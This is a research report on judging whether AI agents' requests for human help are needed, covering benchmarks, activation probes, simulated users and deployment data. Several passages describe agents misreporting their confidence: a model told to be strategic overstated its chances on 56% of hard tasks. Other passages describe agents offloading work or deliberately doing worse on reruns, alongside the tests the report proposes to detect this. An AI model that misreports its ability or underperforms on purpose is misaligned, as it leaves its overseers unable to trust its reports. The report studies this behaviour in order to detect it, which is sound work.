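The agent's requests for help can't explain the whole gain in success. With the informed user, success rose by 21.6 percentage points, but the agent asked for help on only 10% of tasks. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the requests would account for only 10 points. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans before work began and, on 18% of tasks, supplied the final answer when the agent hadn't given one. Neither is included in the count of requests. The same argument applies to the stronger model, whose success rose by 12.3 points with requests on 4.3% of tasks.

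*Magentic-UI* treats its results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. This seems to overestimate real people, who rarely have a written solution available. The informed simulated user also revealed the answer on about 6% of tasks, despite careful prompting.

A separate study with 12 real users suggests why the total number of requests can be uninformative. Each person supervised three web tasks at once. Six thought the agent didn't need to ask for approval before adding an item to a shopping cart, and three objected to having to approve changes of plan they had just requested. But five wanted more clarifying questions when the instructions were vague. The agent asked for permission too often and for information too rarely, and fixing both problems could leave its request rate unchanged. Two people preferred to get several questions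 in one interruption, which would reduce the number of interruptions but not the number of questions.

### How often three models asked, and what the answers were worth

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how often models asked for missing information and how much that information helped. They used 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something the user would normally have to supply. The missing information could be part of the goal (such as the output format), an input (such as where to find the data), a constraint (such as a cut-off date) or background context. The tasks came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code).

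For the count, three models each ran 100 sessions on office tasks, with a tool for asking the user.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in total | Average timing of first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – |

The prompt warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, so these rates don't show how often the models would ask unprompted. Even with this instruction, Gemini never asked.

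GPT-5.2 asked questions more than twice as often as Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, a gap of eight sessions. Gulati and colleagues hypothesize that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because the simulated user supplied the missing information whatever the model asked, so a vague question got the same answer as a precise one. GPT-5.2's questions were also more specific than Claude's. Some other difference between the models probably accounts for the gap.

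To measure the value of the missing information, the researchers removed the tool for asking and supplied the information themselves. They sent it in a message beginning with something like "By the way, I should have mentioned" after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally took with complete instructions. They compared these runs with runs that never received the information and runs that had it from the start. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

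| Missing information | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Input, TheAgentCompany | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
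| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal nearly doubled the chance of success, while providing a missing constraint made no difference, even at the start. A question about either would add one to the count of help requests. On 19 of the 84 tasks, agents could succeed without the missing information, so asking for it would be unnecessary for success even though it was really missing.

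The timing results are less clear than the abstract implies. According to the abstract, any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. But on SWE-Bench Pro, information about the goal raised the chance of success from 0.46 to 0.71 even when it arrived 90% of the way through. Where late information seemed to do harm, the differences were small or came from few cases. For example, the fall from 0.33 to 0.25 for information about inputs on MCP-Atlas is based on 28 combinations of task and model.

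Gulati and colleagues also conclude that none of the models asks within the best window, but they compare the timing of questions on one benchmark with a window found mostly on another. The models asked their questions on office tasks, where information about the goal didn't help at any tested point and success stayed low even with complete instructions. Information about inputs helped most at the 50% point, which is when Claude tended to ask. The evidence for a narrow early window comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, where nobody counted the models' questions.

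A late answer can waste work even if it doesn't affect success. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in runs with complete instructions rose from 0% when the information arrived 10% of the way through a run to 21.7% when it arrived 90% of the way through. This is an upper limit on the waste, because some of those actions were useful exploration.

### Asking again about something already settled

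A count of help requests in a single task can't show whether the person answered the same question last week. In *π-Bench* (2026), five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each work with the agent through 20 sessions that share the same files. Each session starts with a brief request that leaves out several requirements. Some of these, such as how the user likes files named, came up in earlier sessions.

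The simulated user records whether the agent meets each requirement without asking, asks a focused question about it, or does neither, in which case the user has to bring it up. The proactivity score is the share of requirements in the first two groups. A separate completeness score measures how much of the finished work passes a checklist.

To find out how much the history helped, the researchers ran the final task from each group of related sessions without the earlier sessions. Averaged over three models, proactivity fell by 9.5 percentage points and completeness by only 2.5. Completeness fell so little because the simulated user eventually supplied whatever the agent had missed. A real user would have had to explain it again, and a score for the finished task would barely reflect that extra work.

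The proactivity score gives equal credit for remembering and for asking, which makes it a weak test of whether a question was necessary. If Ines settled the naming convention last Tuesday, an agent that asks her about it again scores as well as one that looks it up. The benchmark already records the two outcomes separately, so an evaluator could count the questions whose answers were in an earlier session.

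An agent can also make few requests and still take up a lot of the person's time. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity of nine models (43.1%) and the longest conversations, because it often waited for the user to volunteer each requirement. Its completeness score of 61.6% was about average. *π-Bench* uses the number of turns as a rough measure of the burden on the user, though it notes that some extra turns come from useful questions.

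### How the simulated user affects the count

Most of these tests use a user simulator, a language model or script that plays the person. It answers at once, never gets tired and has no other work to do. A question therefore uses up at most one of the agent's steps, so the agent should ask about almost anything that might help. A high request rate under these conditions isn't good evidence of over-asking, or of how the agent would treat Ines, who may be in a meeting. An evaluator could make the test more realistic by delaying the simulator's replies, leaving some questions unanswered, or limiting it to three answers.

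Simulated users also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations from their customer-service benchmark for errors by the simulated customer. The reviewers checked whether the customer followed its instructions, used its tools correctly and replied naturally and consistently.

| Type of customer service | Conversations reviewed | With a simulator error | With an error that made the task impossible |
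|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If a simulated user makes an error that renders the task impossible, the agent's success rate falls through no fault of the agent. Less serious errors may matter more for counting requests. If the simulated customer gives the wrong order number, the agent has to ask again, and the log contains an extra question that a competent person's answer would have prevented.

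Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated customer can check the phone instead of making up an answer. An evaluator could similarly give the simulator files and tools to consult in other tasks.

Results also depend on the simulated customer's character. In some of the telecom tasks, the customer is an office administrator who is comfortable with phones. In others, it is a retired librarian who gets flustered easily and shares information only when asked. The agents generally succeeded less often with the librarian, and an agent would probably ask her more questions because she volunteers less. Two agents' request rates are therefore comparable only if they dealt with the same simulated people.

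Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested what happens when parts of the user's replies go missing. They let a simulator answer normally, then gave each sentence a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The simulator wasn't told which sentences had been lost. This changes how much of the reply the agent receives without changing what the user knows or wants.

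At the 40% setting, the success rate of a small model trained with fully audible users fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks, and from 85.5% to 74.6% on a set of booking tasks. Asking more often hardly helped. When the researchers told the agent on the booking tasks that replies might be incomplete, it asked about five times as often after a reply with missing words, but success changed by +1.9 percentage points for the untrained model and −1.2 for the trained one.

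They then took 150 booking conversations in which a missing sentence seemed to have removed something the task needed, and continued each one from that point in several ways. Restoring the lost words raised success by 11.0 percentage points. A single request to repeat them, made at that point, recovered 41% of this gain, while asking every time any words were missing recovered only 12%. The 41% is a rough estimate, since it fell to 25% among the 105 conversations where a recheck confirmed the loss, but the single request still helped more than asking every time.

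Bao and colleagues also trained an agent to write down, before each action, what the task needed and what was still missing. On the booking tasks, this agent asked more questions than agents trained in other ways, but it needed fewer replies from the user (5.9 per conversation, versus 7.3 to 10.3) and succeeded more often. Whether it looks more or less dependent on the user than the others therefore depends on whether questions or replies are counted.

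These experiments used only small models, and the agent could see from an "[inaudible]" marker that something was missing. It would get no such sign from a real person who forgot to mention a deadline.

### Labelling each request as needed or not

An evaluator can learn more from a count of requests by labelling each one as needed or unneeded. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that were needed, and recall is the share of needs that the agent asked about. In *MM-tau-p²*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026) had two language models apply such labels to text and voice customer-service conversations.

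Recall was close to 1 throughout, so by this measure the agents rarely failed to ask when they should have. Precision on telecom tasks was about 0.17 according to both judges, which would mean only one clarifying question in six was needed. On retail tasks, however, the judges disagreed. When the agent had a description of the user inferred from the conversation, GPT-4.1 judged 97% of the agent's clarifying questions necessary and GPT-5 judged 25% necessary. A precision score that depends so heavily on the judge can't be used to compare agents until somebody has checked it against reruns or careful human labels.

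Transfers to a person caused similar trouble. If a customer's SIM card is locked, the agent has to pass the case to a human because it can't unlock the card. The judges sometimes counted the transfer as a success and sometimes as a failure, even with similar conversations and the same instructions. Purwar and Choudhary rewrote the instructions to say which cases required a transfer. This settled two of the disputed cases but left three with contradictory verdicts. Harder tasks are more likely to need a transfer, so these errors affect them most. It is safer to decide before the test which tasks require a transfer, as with requests for permission.

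### What to report beside a count

Readers can't judge need from a count of requests unless the evaluator also publishes the agent's success at equal levels of help, the gain per request and the time the person spent helping. Suppose the evaluator runs Kestrel and Heron again with no help available, and measures how long people spent helping them in the original runs. Each of Kestrel's questions took two minutes to answer, each of Heron's requests took ten, and each transferred task took half an hour to finish. A transferred task doesn't count as a success for the agent.

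| | Kestrel | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help | 60% | 66% |
| Success with help | 72% | 72% |
| Extra successes per request | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Time spent on requests | 2.5 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Time spent on transferred tasks | 5 hours | 1 hour |

With help, the agents look equally capable, but Heron does better alone. On average, a request raises success by about the same amount for either agent, but people spent 12.5 minutes on requests for each extra success with Kestrel and 67 minutes with Heron. Comparing the agents with a limit of, say, one request per task would also be useful, because neither could then improve its score just by asking more.

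If help never hurts, it changed the result on 12 of the 25 tasks where Kestrel asked (48%) and on 6 of the 40 where Heron asked (15%). Heron's other 34 requests may have been offloading, except any for permission it was required to get. The evaluator can start with these 34 when choosing which requests to rerun individually.

Kestrel's transfers need a separate check, because they took up twice as much time as its questions. The evaluator could rerun the ten tasks and answer each transfer request by saying that nobody is available to take over. If Kestrel then finishes four of the tasks without exceeding its authority, the original transfers on those four, which took two hours of somebody's time, were probably unnecessary.

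## Whether the agent could tell that it needed help

Reruns of request C, to run the migration, can show that the agent didn't need Ines's help, but not whether the agent could tell. One agent might estimate its chance of success at 30% when it is really 85%, while another might have a reliable sign that it will succeed but ask anyway. Both could produce the same counts in every rerun. Better calibration, meaning estimates that match how often the agent succeeds, would help only the first agent.

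### Predicting need from a model's activations

Such a sign might appear in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked there for signs that a model needs a tool. Their benchmark has 18 small environments, each with tools such as a calculator, a document search or a Python interpreter. Six environments test whether the model can do a calculation unaided, six whether it knows a fact, and six whether it can follow a procedure without mistakes. Each has easy, medium and hard tasks. For example, a model should know the capital of France, but it has to look up a fact about a fictional place. Without tools, six open models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

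*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines need by each model's own performance, because a weak model may need a tool that a strong one can do without. The researchers made each model answer without tools and labelled the tool necessary if the answer was wrong. This is like running an agent without human help, except that the missing help is a tool instead of a person.

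Sun and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether the model needed the tool. It used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained it on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs the tool higher than a randomly chosen task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

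The models' behaviour was much less selective. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. When told that tools were expensive, the models dropped useful calls along with useless ones. On average, they made 0.55 fewer calls per easy task, and accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points. On hard tasks, they made only 0.35 fewer calls per task, and accuracy fell by 11.1 points.

The researchers got better results by using the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that it needed a tool. The model continued from that sentence. Averaged over the six models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points.

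The results behind that average varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points. Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2 points while making about a third fewer calls, but the probe probably contributed little to this. Raising the probe's cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 should have switched many replies to the "solve this directly" opening, yet total calls only fell from 2,976 to 2,804. Starting the reply with either sentence seems to have changed this model's behaviour. The four Qwen models are better evidence for the probe. Their calls fell by 21% to 52%, and none lost more than about 4 points.

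### Why a readable signal is weak evidence of knowledge

The paper's title overstates what a probe can establish. A multiplication involving trillions looks hard to anyone, so the probe may be detecting how hard the task looks rather than anything the model has computed about itself. As a control, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, it gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original. Measuring each model's own need helped a little, but the authors accept that surface cues may still account for part of the signal.

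*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same difficulty in predicting whether a model's answer would be correct. When the model had stated no answer in its first 48 tokens, a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. But across questions, the probe had no advantage over a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text. The activations still had some signal for comparing two answers to the same question, which is more persuasive because the question is equally hard both times.

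An evaluator can make that comparison by testing the probe on several runs of the same task. The comparison has to start partway through the runs, because they all begin with the same prompt and therefore the same activations. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) takes readings after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and uses different tasks for training and testing.

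Even a signal that passes this test may have no effect on what the model does. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that linear probes test whether information is represented, not whether the model uses it. The opening sentences don't show whether the model uses the signal, because an outside classifier made the decision and the researchers put it into words for the model. To find out, they would have to change the activations directly and see whether the tool call disappears, as You and colleagues did with prices. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* attributes most unsuitable tool decisions to the step between recognising need and acting on it. That would fit a habit of using whatever tool is available, with no intention behind it.

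All of this evidence concerns tools, but a request to a person can interrupt their work, and a person may have the authority to grant permission. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) studies something closer to a request for help, using a probe to decide when a student model should ask a teacher model questions. The wider the range of the probe's scores on a problem, the less often the student ended up right, and this pattern was detectable from the student's questions before the teacher answered. If writing a question changes the activations, an evaluator who wants to know what the agent could tell beforehand should probe them before the agent starts writing to Ines.

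To build a probe for requests to people, the evaluator would need access to the model's activations and several hundred requests labelled by rerunning the tasks without help. Even then, the probe's result would be weak evidence about any single request. The probes for tools classified 85% to 89% of tasks correctly. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, 20 of them unnecessary, and the probe is right 88% of the time on both kinds. It would flag about 18 of the unnecessary requests and about 22 of the necessary ones, so more than half of the flagged requests would be false alarms.

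### An outside rule compared with the agent's own choice

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' own decisions to seek support with those made by a rule that learns from experience. The agent first produces an answer alone, then either keeps it or gets support and revises it. In most of the tests, support counts as beneficial if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The missed-support error is the share of these cases in which the agent kept its first answer, which equals one minus the recall of its requests.

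The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping the missed-support error below a chosen limit. The researchers prove that the best policy is to estimate the probability that support would help in each case and ask whenever that probability is above a cut-off. Every request counts equally toward the total, so the agent should prioritize the requests most likely to help.

In practice, the rule has to learn this cut-off, and it only gets data on whether support would have helped when the agent asks. It therefore also makes the agent ask at random in some cases below the cut-off, usually 5% to 20% of them. If one of these random requests is beneficial, the rule lowers the cut-off so that the agent asks more. If a request above the cut-off is beneficial, the rule raises the cut-off slightly. These adjustments balance when the missed-support error is at its limit.

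The researchers also prove that the error stays close to the limit without any assumptions about the tasks, but the guarantee is tight only with a lot of data. With 10% random asking and 95% confidence, the bound is uninformative after 200 beneficial cases, and after 10,000 it still allows the error to exceed the limit by about 20 percentage points. In the experiments, the error stayed closer to the limit than the bound guarantees, settling near it for all three models on all four tasks.

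In the four tasks, support gave the agent more clinical findings for diagnosing patients, database queries for answering questions about tables, details about the home for planning household jobs, and hints from a stronger model for competition mathematics. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it decided for itself whether to ask for support. The last column shows what share of the cases where support was beneficial it would have missed if it had asked equally often but at random.

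| Task | Support was beneficial | Agent asked | Beneficial cases missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Table questions | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 54.3% |
| Household planning | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

On diagnosis, Gemini chose when to ask for help no better than if it had asked at random 47% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B did no better than chance on planning and mathematics. On mathematics, Gemini asked about 15 times as often as help was beneficial, but some of those requests were due to its instructions. It had been told that asking was worthwhile if there was any doubt about its work, and to request help if any step felt uncertain.

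Kiyani and colleagues then set the rule to have the same missed-support error as each agent and compared how often the two asked. A version that learned from a numerical summary of the task asked less often than the agent in all 12 combinations of model and task. Another, which learned to correct the agent's own estimate of whether support would help, asked less often in 11. Using the uncorrected estimate was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than the agent made by itself. Gemini's estimates on mathematics and table questions were about the same whether or not support would have helped.

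This shows that need was more predictable than the agents' behaviour suggested, but it doesn't prove that the agents could tell when they needed help. For Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, the summary came from a separate model that read only the task. The rule also received feedback after every request on whether support had been beneficial, and the agents did not. An agent shown several hundred of its own results might also have chosen better.

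The missed-support error also does not count the correct answers that support makes wrong. Gemini's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 90.8% to 92.2% with support, although support corrected 4.2% of its answers, so it must also have made 2.8% wrong. For Qwen on diagnosis, support corrected 10.6% of answers and made 11.1% wrong, so Qwen did slightly better without it. A rule that limits only missed support would still treat that help as valuable.

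### When misreporting confidence pays

An evaluator who can't read activations might ask the agent why it requested help. Some stated reasons are easy to check. If the agent tells Ines that it can't reach the staging database, the log will show whether it had already connected. A statement such as "I'm only 40% sure I can run this" is harder to check, and it may be wrong because the agent is poorly calibrated or because it gains something by misreporting.

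*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models the second possibility. In each of two rounds, a user has a task worth 1.00. She can do it herself with effort worth 0.50, or delegate it to an agent for a fee of 0.10, which the agent gets even if it fails. The agent privately learns whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, and reports one of those figures. She should delegate only if she believes the chance is above 60%. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how well it performs only if she delegates.

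Honest reporting can't last in this game. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a high report. Claiming 85% on a hard task would then earn the fee without damaging the agent's reputation, so a strategic agent would start bluffing this way. If its reputation is strong enough that she would still trust it after one failure, it should bluff on every hard task. If one failure could lose her trust, it should bluff only when it values the current fee enough relative to the next one.

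The researchers put one language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success, so poor calibration couldn't explain a false report. In about 4,000 trials, the model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where it had been told 15%. It almost never understated its chances, reporting 85% on 98.3% of the easy tasks.

They then gave it real mathematics questions and let it judge its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well inside the game, where the difference in average confidence between the two fell from 28.5 to 13.9 points.

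The prompt described the model as a "STRATEGIC" agent that should maximise its payoff, so the result doesn't show that models misreport unprompted. When the prompt left out the user's objective, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth, and understated its chances on easy tasks. An evaluator who saw only those reports could think the model was being strategic when it had misunderstood the prompt.

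The agent in the game is paid for taking work on, so it gains by overstating its ability, whereas an agent that wants to offload the migration onto Ines gains by understating it. Arghal and colleagues prove that understating can benefit the agent in their game only if the user believes fewer than half of agents are honest, because she has to treat a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. That result depends on the agent being paid when she delegates. If the agent instead saves effort whenever Ines takes over, a low report helps it by persuading her to do so.

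In the game, the user sees the agent's performance only when she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by getting her to do the task. This part of the game does carry over to Ines, because if she runs the migration herself, she never finds out whether the agent could have done it. A weak agent therefore has a motive to ask for help that has nothing to do with saving effort, and reruns without help would expose it.

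An evaluator can test an agent's stated confidence by changing its consequences. Suppose the agent can run the migration successfully 85% of the time. In one version of the test, the evaluator tells it that Ines will take over if it reports less than 50%. In another, it has to run the script whatever it reports. If it reports 40% in the first and 85% in the second, its report depends on who will do the work. A third version could reverse the rule, so that Ines takes over when the agent reports high confidence. An agent avoiding work should then report high confidence, but one that is just cautious about its ability shouldn't.

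### What a claim of deliberate offloading has to show

A claim that the agent deliberately offloaded work onto Ines through request C requires three findings. First, reruns without help have to show that her work wasn't worth the time and effort it took her, and the request can't have been for permission the agent was required to get. Second, the agent has to have a signal, before it asks, that it could manage alone. Third, it has to ask more often when asking saves it more, while its need for help stays the same.

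To test for this last finding, the evaluator could prepare two versions of the migration that the agent completes equally often on its own. One takes a single command and the other takes twelve, but Ines can run either in fifteen minutes. Suppose the agent asks her for help in 4 of 20 runs of the short version and 15 of 20 runs of the long one, a difference of 55 percentage points (interval 24 to 73). If a probe also predicts success equally often for both versions, the agent probably asks more often in the long version because asking saves it more work. That work should be measured in something the agent's training penalized, such as steps or tokens, because otherwise there is little reason to expect the agent to avoid it. The evaluator also needs to check that the agent has not been instructed to involve a person in longer jobs.

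If the agent has no signal of its own competence, misjudgement remains a good explanation, even if it asks for help more on long jobs, because it may wrongly believe it can't do them. If it has the signal but asks equally often in both versions, habit or an instruction is more likely.

The published evidence described here covers only parts of this question. Sun and colleagues show that models call tools they don't need, even though they carry a signal that partly predicts need. The study doesn't show that these calls save the models anything. Arghal and colleagues show that a model's reports follow its payoff, but in the opposite direction and after the researchers told it to be strategic. Neither study tests requests that pass work to a person.

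"Deliberate" also has to be read narrowly, because training that rewarded shorter runs could produce all three findings even if the agent had no intention. Reasoning such as "I could do this, but it's quicker to ask her" would strengthen the case, but its absence wouldn't weaken it much, because a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what drove a decision.

The first finding is also less reliable if the agent prefers to avoid the work. Such an agent might make a poor attempt when rerun without help, and its failures would make Ines's help seem necessary. The evaluator can check for this by adding reruns in which a failed migration sends the agent back to the beginning, so that a poor attempt creates more work for it. If success without help rises from 50% to 85% in these reruns, the original reruns made help seem more necessary than it was.

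## Evidence from deployed agents

Companies that deploy agents have records of far more requests for help than any benchmark contains, and real people answer those requests. But the records usually show only what happened after someone helped, so it is much easier to learn from them how often an agent asks, and what it asks for, than whether it needed to ask.

### Why Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent much like the one Ines uses, and can follow its sessions from start to finish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the sessions for privacy reasons, so Claude read them, gave a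 reason for each stop and grouped similar reasons.

The first two columns below give the most common reasons why Claude stopped itself. The third applies this report's definition of a necessary request.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | When the request would be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user has a preference that Claude can't find out and that matters |
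| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude can't run the test or read the result itself |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The gap affects the work, and nothing in the files fills it |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Claude has no authorised way to get them |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user hasn't already approved the action |

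The requests for credentials resemble request A, for the staging password. The 21% for diagnostic information are the most suspicious, because they could include many requests like C, where the agent asked Ines to run a script it could have run itself. But they could also be mostly requests to check how a page looks on a real phone. Anthropic would need to know which tools Claude had in each session to tell these apart.

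Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than interruptions did. Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude could also produce this pattern by offloading work to people, since harder tasks contain more work to hand over. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts, may also add stops on large tasks.

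In the same study, human involvement moved in the opposite direction, falling as tasks became more complex. In nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is probably because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

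Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success makes it less likely that Claude had started guessing instead of asking. But the model may have improved, the staff may have learned to write better instructions, or they may have stopped intervening when it wasn't useful. The number of interventions also depends on the user's habits. Among users generally, people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%, although they also let Claude run without approval more often.

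None of these figures measures how many questions Claude needed to ask, because nobody observed what it would have done without the answers. The published numbers would be the same even if half of the remaining 3.3 interventions were unnecessary.

### Handovers in Alibaba's customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent that handled standardised enquiries, and dealt with all other customers themselves. The 345 in the control group handled every chat without the agent. Because the assignment was random, the control group's results can be used to estimate what would have happened in the treatment group without the agent.

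In both groups, Alibaba labelled the chats that were suitable for the agent, so the researchers could compare similar chats. These "AI-eligible" chats made up 5.8% of the 680,676 in the study. The supervising worker took over a chat when a monitoring algorithm flagged it, or earlier if they thought it was going badly. The agent didn't decide when to ask for help, so the experiment tests the value of handovers and provides little evidence about the agent's judgement.

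The randomisation supports the following comparisons between the two groups of workers.

| Effect of giving workers the agent | All chats | AI-eligible chats | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −3% | −15% | −2% |
| Customer came back within seven days | +0.3 points | +2.3 points | +0.2 points |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.06 | −0.41 | +0.09 |

The second row shows customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue, the study's measure of whether the problem was resolved. None of the row's three changes is statistically significant, but the agent may well have left more problems unresolved. For AI-eligible chats, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to +5.2 percentage points, and the increase became significant when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

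Wang and colleagues then grouped the 11,069 chats the agent handled by what led to a handover, and matched each with a similar chat from the control group. The differences below come from those matched chats.

| What led to the handover | Share of chats | Length | Came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
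| Algorithm flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which makes the last reduction in length look like 65%. The tables here convert them.)

On these figures, a person who takes over a technical problem gets about the same result as one who handled the chat from the start, but takes longer. A person who takes over after the agent has upset the customer does much worse. When workers stepped in early, fewer customers came back, though the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.1).

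These are only subgroup contrasts, because the randomisation doesn't cover the type of handover. Matching on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker couldn't identify the control customers who would have become frustrated with the agent. Customers who get frustrated easily may also give human workers low ratings, in which case part of the 0.93-point drop comes from the customers themselves.

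The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that early intervention is essential. After taking over from an agent that had upset the customer, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because the chat seemed beyond saving. But nobody randomised when workers stepped in, and they may have done so early mainly in chats that were easier to save. Alibaba also paid them for an AI-eligible chat whether or not they took it over, so they had a financial reason to leave difficult chats alone.

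Even the randomised comparisons don't establish that the handovers were necessary, because their control group consists of people working without the agent. Necessity depends on how well the agent would have done if no one had taken over. Alibaba could test this by randomly ignoring a small share of the algorithm's flags on low-stakes enquiries, letting the agent continue, and comparing those chats with flagged chats that a worker took over.

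Whether a person was needed also depends on which outcome matters. In chats that nobody took over, customers came back about as often as in the matched control chats, but they gave much lower ratings. Weighting the four rating differences by the number of chats suggests that these chats account for about two-thirds of the total drop in ratings. The agent apparently solved the customers' problems in a way they didn't like.

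The effect on other customers is better established. Workers with the agent switched away from their other chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one, and the ratings for those chats rose. A handover therefore probably also takes attention away from other customers, which isn't captured by the time spent on the handed-over chat.

### Interventions in OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported on the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours "involved 1 or more interventions". OpenAI used an agentic AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

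The published figure shows only that interventions took place. The report doesn't define an intervention or say how anyone decided that one was needed, but it says that agents "still require significant human steering". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also says that more than half of these tasks "required" an intervention.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of this rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

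The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, a summary accompanying Udinmwen (2026), describes the other 75% of those coding tasks as failures, but some may have succeeded after a researcher helped.

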